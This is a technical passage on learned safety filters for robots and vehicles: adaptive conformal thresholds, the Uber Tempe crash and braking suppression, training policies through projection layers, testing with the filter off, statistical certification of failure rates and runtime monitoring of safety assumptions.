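A fixed threshold can become too lenient when conditions change. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold while the machine is running. ACoFi uses a value function to predict how safe a proposed action is. After the action, it calculates a new estimate from the next image. If the prediction was higher than this estimate, the difference is the shortfall.

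The filter stores the past shortfalls and adds an allowance to its threshold, so that an action must look safer when recent predictions have been too optimistic. The allowance is a percentile of the shortfalls, and the percentile itself changes after every step:

α(next) = α(now) + λ(α − e)

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and e is 1 if the latest shortfall exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. The filter sets the allowance at the percentile 1 − α(now). Suppose α and α(now) are both 0.2 and λ is 0.05. The allowance is then the 80th percentile. An error lowers α(now) to 0.16, which moves the allowance to the 84th percentile. A step without an error raises α(now) by only 0.01. If errors continue until α(now) is close to zero, the filter switches to its safety policy regardless of the action's score.

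With these settings, the share of errors over T steps is at most 0.2 + 17/T, or 21.7% for 1,000 steps. Like the adaptive margin's guarantee, this bound limits only the long-run average, so 200 errors in 1,000 steps would satisfy it even if they all happened in a row while the machine was passing an obstacle.

An error in this sense means that the learned safety value turned out lower than the filter had allowed for, which is also different from a false negative. If the value function is wrong about what is dangerous, the machine can crash without the filter recording an error, as in the slippery zone described earlier.

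Huriot and colleagues compared the adaptive threshold with a fixed one on a simulated car that used camera images to reach goals among obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is negative.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36 | 1.2 |
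| Adaptive, 10% target | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive threshold with a 20% target reduced unsafe steps to about a quarter of the number with the fixed threshold, and the car reached as many goals. But with either filter, the car reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did without one. The learned value function that the filter uses also determines which steps count as unsafe, so the number of unsafe steps does not measure how many collisions the filter prevented.

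### When false alarms make a machine less safe

A needless fallback can cause an accident, so false positives can reduce safety as well as performance, though designers often count only false negatives as a safety problem. In the example above, the stricter threshold adds about 440 needless refusals for each miss it avoids. If more than one in 440 of those refusals leads to an accident as serious as the one avoided, the stricter threshold makes the machine more dangerous.

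Frequent false alarms also put pressure on people to loosen the threshold, delay the response or switch the check off. Some cars let the driver switch it off. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in 2026 that drivers using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system could turn off automatic emergency braking.

Uber designed its self-driving test cars to delay emergency braking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the delay, which was called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it was concerned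 that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

An emergency meant a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The one-second delay therefore applied only when the car needed to brake hardest.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
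| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The software plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The software predicts a collision and can no longer steer around her, so action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |

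Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not determine that she was crossing. After the second in which braking was suppressed, it still did not brake hard, because its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

The delay in braking and the car's limit on how fast braking could build up both contributed to the speed of the impact. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation, if it had started emergency braking at the start of that period, within its limit, it would have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63. If it had also used the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 35 km/h.

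The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But Uber's design relied on her as the main protection in an emergency and gave her no alert when suppression began. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

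A simple count of detected and missed hazards would hide this kind of failure. The software predicted the collision, so a log might record a true positive even though the response came too late. An assessor should count a detection as a miss if the fallback starts too late to work.

Uber removed action suppression after the crash and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This evidence is limited because the new tests ran at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, and Uber had changed other parts of the software at the same time, including one change that made it keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking with more than 4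 seconds left. Better tracking would have let the car start braking before the situation became an emergency.

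## Training the policy and testing it without the layer

When a check misses an unsafe action, the machine executes it, so the risk also depends on how often the policy proposes unsafe actions. A check that misses 2% of them lets through an average of 0.2 per run if the policy proposes 10 per run, as in the earlier example, and 4 if it proposes 200.

Training behind a layer can produce such a policy. Suppose the robot is near the wall and the policy outputs an acceleration of +1, but the layer executes 0 instead. The robot doesn't crash, and the policy gets the same reward as if it had output 0, so nothing in its training discourages the unsafe action.

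Yang, Werner and colleagues measured this effect in *CBF-RL* (2025), using a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with or without a safety filter, and with or without a safety reward that penalised actions the filter would change. The table shows how often each policy succeeded on 1,000 random courses.

| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
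|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When tested without a filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the policy trained with no protection, which had at least experienced collisions. Most of the improvement in these tests came from the safety reward. Adding a filter to the safety reward during training gained only 0.8 percentage points, or about 4 points when the robot's motion included random disturbances.

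### Two ways to train through a projection layer

Many learning algorithms train a critic alongside the policy and adjust the policy to raise the critic's estimate of future reward. Because a projection layer can change an action before it is executed, the designer must decide whether the critic scores the proposed action or the executed one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares treating the layer as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. In the first case, the critic scores the proposed action and learns the layer's effect from experience. The learning algorithm needs no changes. In the second, the critic scores the executed action, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection to calculate how changing the proposal would change the executed action.

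The best achievable return is provably the same either way. For algorithms such as A2C, which choose actions at random from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of states, even the training updates are identical. The two options differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy always proposes the same action in a given state.

### Action aliasing

In action aliasing, the layer turns many proposed actions into the same executed action. If the robot's acceptable accelerations run from −2 to 0, proposals of +0.5, +1 and +2 all become 0. They lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner gets no signal about which of them was closest to being safe.

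If the layer is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives all three proposals the same score, so its slope there is zero and gives the algorithm no direction for adjusting the policy. If the layer is part of the policy, the derivative of the projection is zero, because a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action. With several actuators, the learner loses only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary of the acceptable set.

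Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm when the layer is part of the policy. In practice, a critic is only approximate and usually keeps some slope, whereas the derivative of the projection is exactly zero.

The usual remedy is a correction penalty, which subtracts w times the squared size of the correction from the reward. With w = 0.3, the three proposals lose 0.075, 0.3 and 1.2, so the learner again has a reason to move towards 0. The penalty is not enough when the layer is part of the policy, because the derivative of the projection is still zero. One alternative adds the squared correction to the policy's training objective, but this term covers only the present step and pushes proposals no further than the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future penalties from the proposed action and can move the policy into the interior of the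 acceptable set.

They tested these methods on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average return with TD3, and values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the return with the best of four weights.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, correction penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, added objective | Policy, second critic |
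|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, making the layer part of the policy did clearly worse than making it part of the environment on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. On every task, the policy version with the better of its two remedies matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, but it took about 4 to 12 times as long to train. Choosing the best weight after the fact also makes all the remedies look better than they are.

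The penalty's weight also has to be chosen carefully. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut corrections from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. In the building, a weight of 1 eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the navigation task with A2C, a weight of 1 raised corrections from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2.

Kushwaha and Biron found that aliasing can also stop learning when the layer is part of the environment. On their cart-pole tasks, 4 of 10 training runs stalled from the start, with returns between 8 and 32 instead of about 136. In one stalled run, the filter turned 55% of the action range into a single action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

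A correction penalty with a weight of 0.3 restored all four runs, while a weight of 1 restored one of them only partly. When the critic was trained on executed actions but the policy still used it to judge proposed ones, one cart-pole run stalled despite the penalty. That run broke a protected constraint in 92% of its test episodes, even with the filter on.

### What happened with the filter off

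Kushwaha and Biron then tested their trained policies with the filters switched off. The table gives the share of episodes that broke a constraint the filter was meant to enforce. It also includes policies trained without a filter, but these ran on different test episodes, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| Task | SAC, trained without filter | SAC, filter on | SAC, filter off | PPO, trained without filter | PPO, filter on | PPO, filter off |
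|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance | 32.4% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 35.2% |
| Cart-pole, follow a path | 58.0% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 74.4% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Quadrotor 2D, follow a path | 39.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 40.0% | 7.2% | 37.0% |
| Quadrotor 3D, hold position | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 24.2% |
| Quadrotor 3D, follow a path | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 2.6% | 3.8% |

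SAC learned to respect the limits almost by itself on the two-dimensional path task, but on cart-pole balancing it was about as unsafe without its filter as a policy trained without one. On the remaining quadrotor task, holding position in two dimensions, no policy was unsafe with or without a filter. The PPO policies depended on their filters more, possibly in part because they had trained without the correction penalty, though they also used a different learning algorithm.

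With SAC on the quadrotors, an accident in these tests required both the policy and the filter to fail. On cart-pole balancing, the filter was almost the only defence. Even when a policy is safe by itself, it and the filter can fail from the same cause. Extra mass, for example, made both fail on the three-dimensional quadrotors, which dropped below their altitude limit.

A policy can also perform as well after the filter is removed and still be unsafe. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without exceeding them.

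| Weight of the correction penalty | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The penalty weight that gave the best score with the filter on produced a policy that could barely fly with it off. A weight of 10 lowered the filtered score only slightly and, on average, removed the policy's dependence on the filter, though the unfiltered scores varied widely. But at every weight, the policies broke constraints once the filter was off, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping it even after training with a penalty.

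By contrast, Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with a filter and a safety reward, then removed the filter because noisy estimates of the robot's state make it hard to run on the real machine. Without the filter, the robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. These demonstrations give no failure rate, but in the simpler navigation task, removing the filter from a policy trained the same way raised failures from 1.0% to 7.3%.

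### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

The clearest benefit of training with the layer is safety during learning, which matters most when the policy trains on a real machine. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulation, the quadrotor broke constraints on 0.22% of training steps when they filtered its actions, penalised corrections and started every episode from a recoverable state. With ordinary training, it broke them on 67% to 83% of steps, depending on the penalty for violations.

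The final policy can also perform better, because it has learned to work with the corrections. In tests with the filter on, the simulated drone scored 214 after filtered training and 200 after ordinary training. On a real drone, the scores were 316 and 264, out of a maximum of 375. Ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty for violations came close, at 210 in simulation and 312 on the real drone. Filtered training needed fewer steps to reach a score of 200 in simulation, but it took longer overall because each step was about five times slower.

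Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that filtered training need not reduce the final return. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the recoverable set. The best policy trained in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, then achieves the same return as the best policy that is always safe. In their tests with a simulated car, no violations occurred during training with a filter that simulated a fallback before accepting each action, but some occurred with a filter based on a learned value function. Returns with filtering matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

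The theorem guarantees nothing about the policy without its filter. With a perfect filter, an unsafe proposal carries no penalty, so a policy that always outputs full acceleration and leaves the braking to the filter can be optimal. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, and describes policies that learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

Adding the layer after training lets a designer protect an existing policy, or change the layer without retraining. How much the return drops depends on how far the policy's learned behavior conflicts with the constraint. When Kushwaha and Biron added filters to trained SAC policies, the average return fell from 138 to 133 on the cart-pole tasks and stayed at 219 on the quadrotors. On the running robots it fell from 7,267 to 543, because the policies had learned to run far above the speed limit.

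If the layer is available during training, it is better to train the policy with the layer and a penalty on its corrections, then keep the layer on in operation. Whether or not the policy was trained with the layer, the designer has to measure the margin again on the final policy, because a margin calibrated on one policy can fail on another.

### Reducing interventions

A fixed penalty for each intervention is hard to tune. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) found that in a navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while with a penalty of 0.1 the policy put avoiding interventions before everything else and performed badly.

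The shield checks the robot's motion several times during each action and starts a failsafe stop if it can't verify the next part. Two new methods correct actions earlier by checking the whole action in advance, together with the stop that would follow it. If the action might trigger a stop, one method tries random replacements, and the other shortens the planned movement so that it ends before the obstacle.

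For a simulated robot arm working near a person, both methods cut failsafe stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. Random replacement helped less in the navigation tasks, where it often found no acceptable action. Neither method necessarily makes the policy's own proposals safer, so failsafe stops can be rare even when many proposals had to be corrected first.

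### A test with and without the layer

A designer can measure how much a policy depends on its layer by running both in simulation.

1. Freeze the policy and the layer. Choose starting states and disturbances, including states close to the constraints, and use the same ones in every run.
2. Run the policy with the layer on. At each step, log the proposed action, the executed action and the size of the correction as a share of half the actuator's range. If the robot proposes +1 and executes 0, the correction is 0.5, because its range runs from −2 to +2.
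3. Run the policy with the layer off, but let the check continue to log which actions it would have refused.
4. Run the policy again with the layer on, but ignore the check on a few randomly chosen steps. This is closer to an occasional missed hazard than switching the layer off completely, which can take the policy into states it never met in training.
5. For each run, report the share of unsafe episodes and of completed tasks. For the runs with the layer on, add the share of corrected steps, the largest corrections and the longest unbroken series of them.

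| | Mostly safe with the layer off | Often unsafe with the layer off |
|---|---|---|
| Few corrections | The layer is a last defence | The policy relies on the layer at a few critical moments |
| Many corrections | The layer may be refusing safe actions | The layer does much of the controlling |

Counting the layer's corrections can't replace testing the policy with the layer off. Kushwaha and Biron's filter changed only 1.2% of the PPO policy's actions in cart-pole balancing, compared with 9.4% in the three-dimensional quadrotor's position-holding task. Yet without the filter, the cart-pole policy was unsafe in 35.2% of episodes and the quadrotor policy in 24.2%.

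## Testing the whole system and wording the claim

Suppose an engineer has tested each part of a robot separately, always with a clean camera. The policy proposes an unsafe action in 10% of episodes, the check misses 2% of unsafe actions, and the fallback fails 1% of the times it runs. Combining these figures gives an estimate of collisions in about 0.3% of episodes. If the lens is dirty in 1% of real episodes, and the robot then drives into an obstacle that neither the policy nor the check can see, that cause alone produces collisions in 1% of episodes, even though each component figure is correct for the conditions of its own test.

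When the parts of a system run together, in what engineers call the closed loop, each part changes the conditions the others face. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated perception model does not establish that the machine will intervene in time.

A proof can connect the component results, but someone has to supply it. *ScenicProver* (2025) gives the example of one car following another. One component must report the distance to within a given error, and others must brake when that distance is short. The designer may still need to supply a machine-checked proof that these properties together prevent a crash. If a component violates its contract, the proof no longer applies, and according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), such contracts cannot measure how safe the system then is.

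### Counting whole episodes

The alternative is to run the complete system many times and count the episodes in which it breaks a constraint at any step. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance that N independent episodes all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 5% and N = 59, this is 4.8%, and it is lower for any larger p. So 59 episodes without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

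If some episodes fail, the binomial distribution gives the number of failures a test can allow. A machine with a true failure rate of 5% averages 15 failures in 300 episodes. It has a 3.4% chance of eight or fewer and a 6.5% chance of nine or fewer, so a test meant to show a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence can allow at most eight.

| Episodes | Most failures allowed | Highest observed rate that passes |
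|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 8 | 2.7% |

A machine that meets the target can still fail this test. One with a true rate of 3% passes the 300-episode test only about 45% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% almost always passes.

The episodes must be independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) resets the simulator before each episode and draws a new starting state and new noise. Running a deterministic simulator 59 times from the same starting state counts as only one test.

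### Choosing a margin by testing

Kushwaha and Biron used the 300-episode test to choose the filter's margin, because margins calibrated on recorded data had failed on trained policies. Before collecting any test data, they fixed six candidates at 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times the existing margin. They tested them in that order, each on fresh episodes, and stopped at the first with more than eight unsafe episodes. They then chose the last candidate that had passed.

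The procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning a margin whose true risk exceeds 5%. Suppose that multiples of 8, 4 and 2 are safe enough and the rest, starting with 1, are not. The procedure stops at the first failed test, so it can return an unsafe multiple only if 1 passes. That test uses fresh episodes, so an unsafe margin passes it at most 5% of the time. This holds regardless of how accurate the filter's model is.

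Testing all six candidates and keeping any that passed would be less reliable. If all six had a risk just above 5%, the chance that at least one passed would be 19%. The usual remedy is a stricter limit for each candidate, as in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026). With six candidates, the limit would drop from eight failures in 300 to six.

Kushwaha and Biron applied their procedure to 80 policies, from five training runs of each of two learning algorithms on each of eight tasks. It certified 68. They then ran 200 more episodes with each certified policy, and the highest share of unsafe episodes for any policy was 4.0%, below the 5% limit. The 12 policies without a certificate were all quadrotor policies trained with PPO. Their risk was about 7% on one task and about 3% on the other two, and 3% is often too close to the limit for 300 episodes to show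 that the risk is below it.

For SAC policies on the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, the procedure removed the margin altogether with almost no loss of return. The running robots needed larger margins, and they paid for them:

| SAC policies | Return, existing margin | Return, certified margin | Unsafe episodes, existing margin | Unsafe episodes, certified margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,546 | 318 | 79.7% | 0.1% |
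| HalfCheetah | 2,710 | 1,878 | 28.0% | 0.1% |

The certified policies are safe largely because they move slowly.

The order in which the candidates are tested also matters. On the cart-pole tasks, the constraints conflicted at the largest margin, so the procedure stopped before it reached the smaller ones. Kushwaha and Biron then fixed a second order that started at the existing margin, and all 20 policies passed on fresh episodes. Because they chose this order after the first had failed, the chance of a wrong certificate over both attempts is at most 10%, not 5%.

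The test also works on policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed unchanged and 114 passed after Kushwaha and Biron added a filter.

### What the certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one frozen controller, one distribution of starting states and one environment, here a simulated one. Retraining the policy or letting the margin adapt during operation produces a different controller, which the test did not cover.

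Small changes in the environment can make a policy fail much more often. GS and colleagues tested a policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal. Without noise, it failed in 2.9% of 10,000 episodes. When they added sensor noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range, it failed in 38.9%. In most of those failures the robot never reached the goal, but the share of episodes with a safety violation also rose, from 2.1% to 11.2%.

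A designer can make the certificate cover more conditions by drawing a disturbance at random for each episode. Kushwaha and Biron did this with six scenarios: normal conditions, a delayed action, a constant error in the action, 5% more mass, 5% less mass, and a steady downward force. Of the 20 quadrotor policies trained with SAC, 19 passed. On the three-dimensional tasks, the certified margins reduced unsafe episodes under this mixture from 19.3% to 1.0%. No cart-pole policy passed, because no margin could make up for the delay.

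This certificate limits the average failure rate over the mixture. If the six scenarios are equally likely, an overall limit of 5% permits failure in 30% of the episodes with extra mass, as long as the other five scenarios have no failures. To make a claim about each disturbance, the designer has to test each one separately and use a stricter limit to allow for the number of tests. GS and colleagues did this for nine combinations of disturbed sensor readings and disturbed actions. One policy for a four-legged robot passed in seven of them and failed in the two that combined the strongest action disturbance with disturbed readings.

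### Errors in the test itself

Kushwaha and Biron found that their benchmark, Safe-Control-Gym, silently replaced the starting ranges they had set for the quadrotors with its own defaults. As a result, about a third of the two-dimensional episodes and two thirds of the three-dimensional ones began outside the angle limits. The default path for the three-dimensional drone also required it to exceed its speed limit on 41% of steps. No filter can prevent a violation that exists before its first action, so starting episodes outside the limits makes a safety layer look worse than it is.

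It can also make a layer look better in a comparison. An earlier version of the study reported 96.8% fewer violations on quadrotor tracking, measured with these starts and this path. After correcting both, Kushwaha and Biron withdrew the claim, because the drone still broke the limits its filter did not enforce.

The definition of a failure can have an even larger effect. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure only if its total cost exceeds a budget. For one policy under small disturbances, the average upper bound on the failure rate was 3.3% with a budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25. A reader who sees only "certified below 5%" would not know that many smaller violations were not counted as failures.

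Episodes that end early can hide risk, because they leave less time for a violation. One policy for a simulated car broke the safety budget in only 3.7% of episodes, but failed to complete the task in 10.1%. GS and colleagues count either event as a failure. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) similarly gives unfinished episodes the worst possible score. A combined rate does not distinguish a robot that stands still from one that crashes, so it is better to report safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure separately, following the categories in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*.

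Even a perfect score may be weak evidence about the policy. In a test by Goodall and Belardinelli, a simulated hopping robot stayed safe in every run and earned the full reward for staying upright. But the shield had overridden the policy at every step, so the result is evidence only about the backup controller.

Averages over training runs can also hide a bad policy. In Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole experiments, the run that stalled despite the correction penalty had a return of only 31, but its group of five runs averaged 115.

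### Five kinds of claim

People use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for a model | A proof, a verified safe start, and evidence that the model covers everything the real machine may do | Whether the machine stays within the model |
| Probable for one step | Calibration data from the same policy and conditions | How many steps of an episode will fail |
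| A long-run average | A proof for the adaptive rule, and a long enough run | When the errors happen |
| Probable for an episode | Independent episodes of the frozen system, or a proof that adds up the risk of the steps | Other machines, starts and disturbances |
| No failure observed | A record of what the machine did | The failure rate, unless the runs were independent and representative |

It is easy to read too much into a long-run average. With the adaptive threshold of Huriot and colleagues, the average may cover several tasks, and one task can have far more than its share of the errors.

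A proved guarantee for a whole episode may look weaker than the test results beside it. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli allowed a risk of 0.01% at each of 1,000 steps. These risks add up to 10%, so the proof guarantees a 90% probability of a safe episode, although every test run was safe. The proof assumes that the learned model is well calibrated, that its errors are approximately normally distributed, and that the backup can keep the robot in a known set of states. In some of their other tasks, violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated.

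A proof can also rest on a measured quantity. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a threshold estimated from tests is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. If a barrier proof uses a margin taken from recorded residuals, its conclusion is only as reliable as the recordings.

The weakest claim is that nothing has gone wrong so far. Twenty demonstrations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence, and that bound holds only if the demonstrations were independent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an absence of recorded harm in real use may reflect limited exposure, cautious use or chance.

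The claim also has to define what counts as a violation. Krasowski and colleagues explain that proofs for vehicles and robots often use a weaker notion, "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable violations caused by others. A car that is safe in this sense may still be in a collision.

### A model wording

A complete claim could follow this pattern:

> Controller [version] with safety layer [version] keeps [constraints] throughout [length of episode] in at least [x]% of episodes, at [y]% confidence. The evidence is [n] independent episodes with [k] failures, from [starting states] in [environment and disturbances]. The layer does not enforce [other constraints]. On [test data], the check accepted [a]% of unsafe actions and refused [b]% of safe ones. After a refusal, the machine [fallback]. It reached a safe resting state in [c] of [d] tests. The claim assumes [model, sensing,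 timing and hardware] and no longer applies if [changes].

Kushwaha and Biron list "formal pointwise safety at no cost in performance" among the claims from their earlier versions that the corrected study does not support. For one of their SAC policies on the three-dimensional path-following task, the pattern gives:

> In simulation, this policy and filter keep the quadrotor above its minimum altitude throughout at least 95% of episodes, at 95% confidence. The evidence is 300 independent episodes, of which at most eight failed. Each episode starts well inside the limits and follows a path that respects the speed limit. The filter does not enforce the limits on velocity, angles and rotation rates, and similar policies broke at least one of them on 12.6% of steps. The check's error rates are unknown. If no action satisfies the altitude constraint, the filter relaxes the constraint, and there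 is no separate backup. The claim assumes the original mass. With 5% more mass, the quadrotor broke its altitude limit in every test episode.

The figures for the other limits and the extra mass come from tests with the calibrated margin. The certified filter has no such margin, so a final version would need new measurements. "No cost in performance" is true of this task, where the average return was 213 with the filter and 212 without it, but it is not true of Walker.

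### Monitoring the assumptions

The claim holds only while its assumptions do, so the machine has to check them as it runs. *Assured autonomy* (2025) suggests watching the remaining safety margin and how often a constraint limits the action, among other signals. The thresholds and responses below are examples for a wheeled robot.

| Assumption | Signal | Alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
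| The readings are recent | Age of each reading when the command takes effect | Older than the delay the margin allows for | Brake |
| The model predicts well | Residuals | Beyond the margin more often than in the tests | Slow down, then stop |
| An acceptable action exists | Slack for each constraint | Any positive value, if the penalty is exact | Run the backup |
| The layer finishes in time | Computing time | A missed deadline | Run the backup approved at the last step |
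| The machine matches the one tested | Load, software version, braking test | Outside the tested range | Do not start |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying each assumption, the signal used to check it and how often, the rule for raising an alarm, the response and its deadline, and who may clear the alarm. For example, if the assumption is that position readings are at most 0.1 seconds old, the system could check the timestamp at every step, raise an alarm for any older reading, and brake within 0.05 seconds.

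A monitor also needs a way to report that a condition's status is unknown. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes established, violated and unknown conditions. For example, if a camera freezes, the predicted and observed images of a stationary scene may agree perfectly, and a monitor that checks only residuals would report no problem.

A sensor can fail just after passing a check, so the margin has to include the distance the robot travels before the monitor can detect the failure.

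Some residuals exceed even a well-calibrated margin, so a single miss does not show that the model has stopped working. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, instead accumulate evidence over the episode. Their barrier B has the opposite sign to the ones described so far: it is at least 1 outside the safe set, and it must not rise on average. A score starts at 1, and after each step the monitor multiplies it by

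1 + λ × (change in B)

where the monitor chooses λ before it sees the change and keeps it small enough that the score cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 during an episode is at most 1 in 20. If B rises by 0.02 at every step and λ is 5, each step multiplies the score by 1.1, and the alarm comes after 32 steps.

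An alarm means the data no longer support the certificate. It does not predict a crash. A crash can also come before the alarm, because the guarantee limits only false alarms. In a test with a learned robot policy, Cao and colleagues linked the alarm to a prepared intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. Monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

The response must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. A robot that has lost track of its position can still brake, but it cannot safely drive back to a charging station on its map. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre had this weakness because it relied on sensors that had located the pedestrian incorrectly.

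After the first response, the machine should resume only when the cause has been resolved. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts and recording near misses and trends. For example, a filter that intervenes more often each week may reveal worn brakes or a heavier load before the machine violates any constraint. If the engineers then retrain the policy or change the margin, they have a new controller and must restart the count of test episodes from zero.
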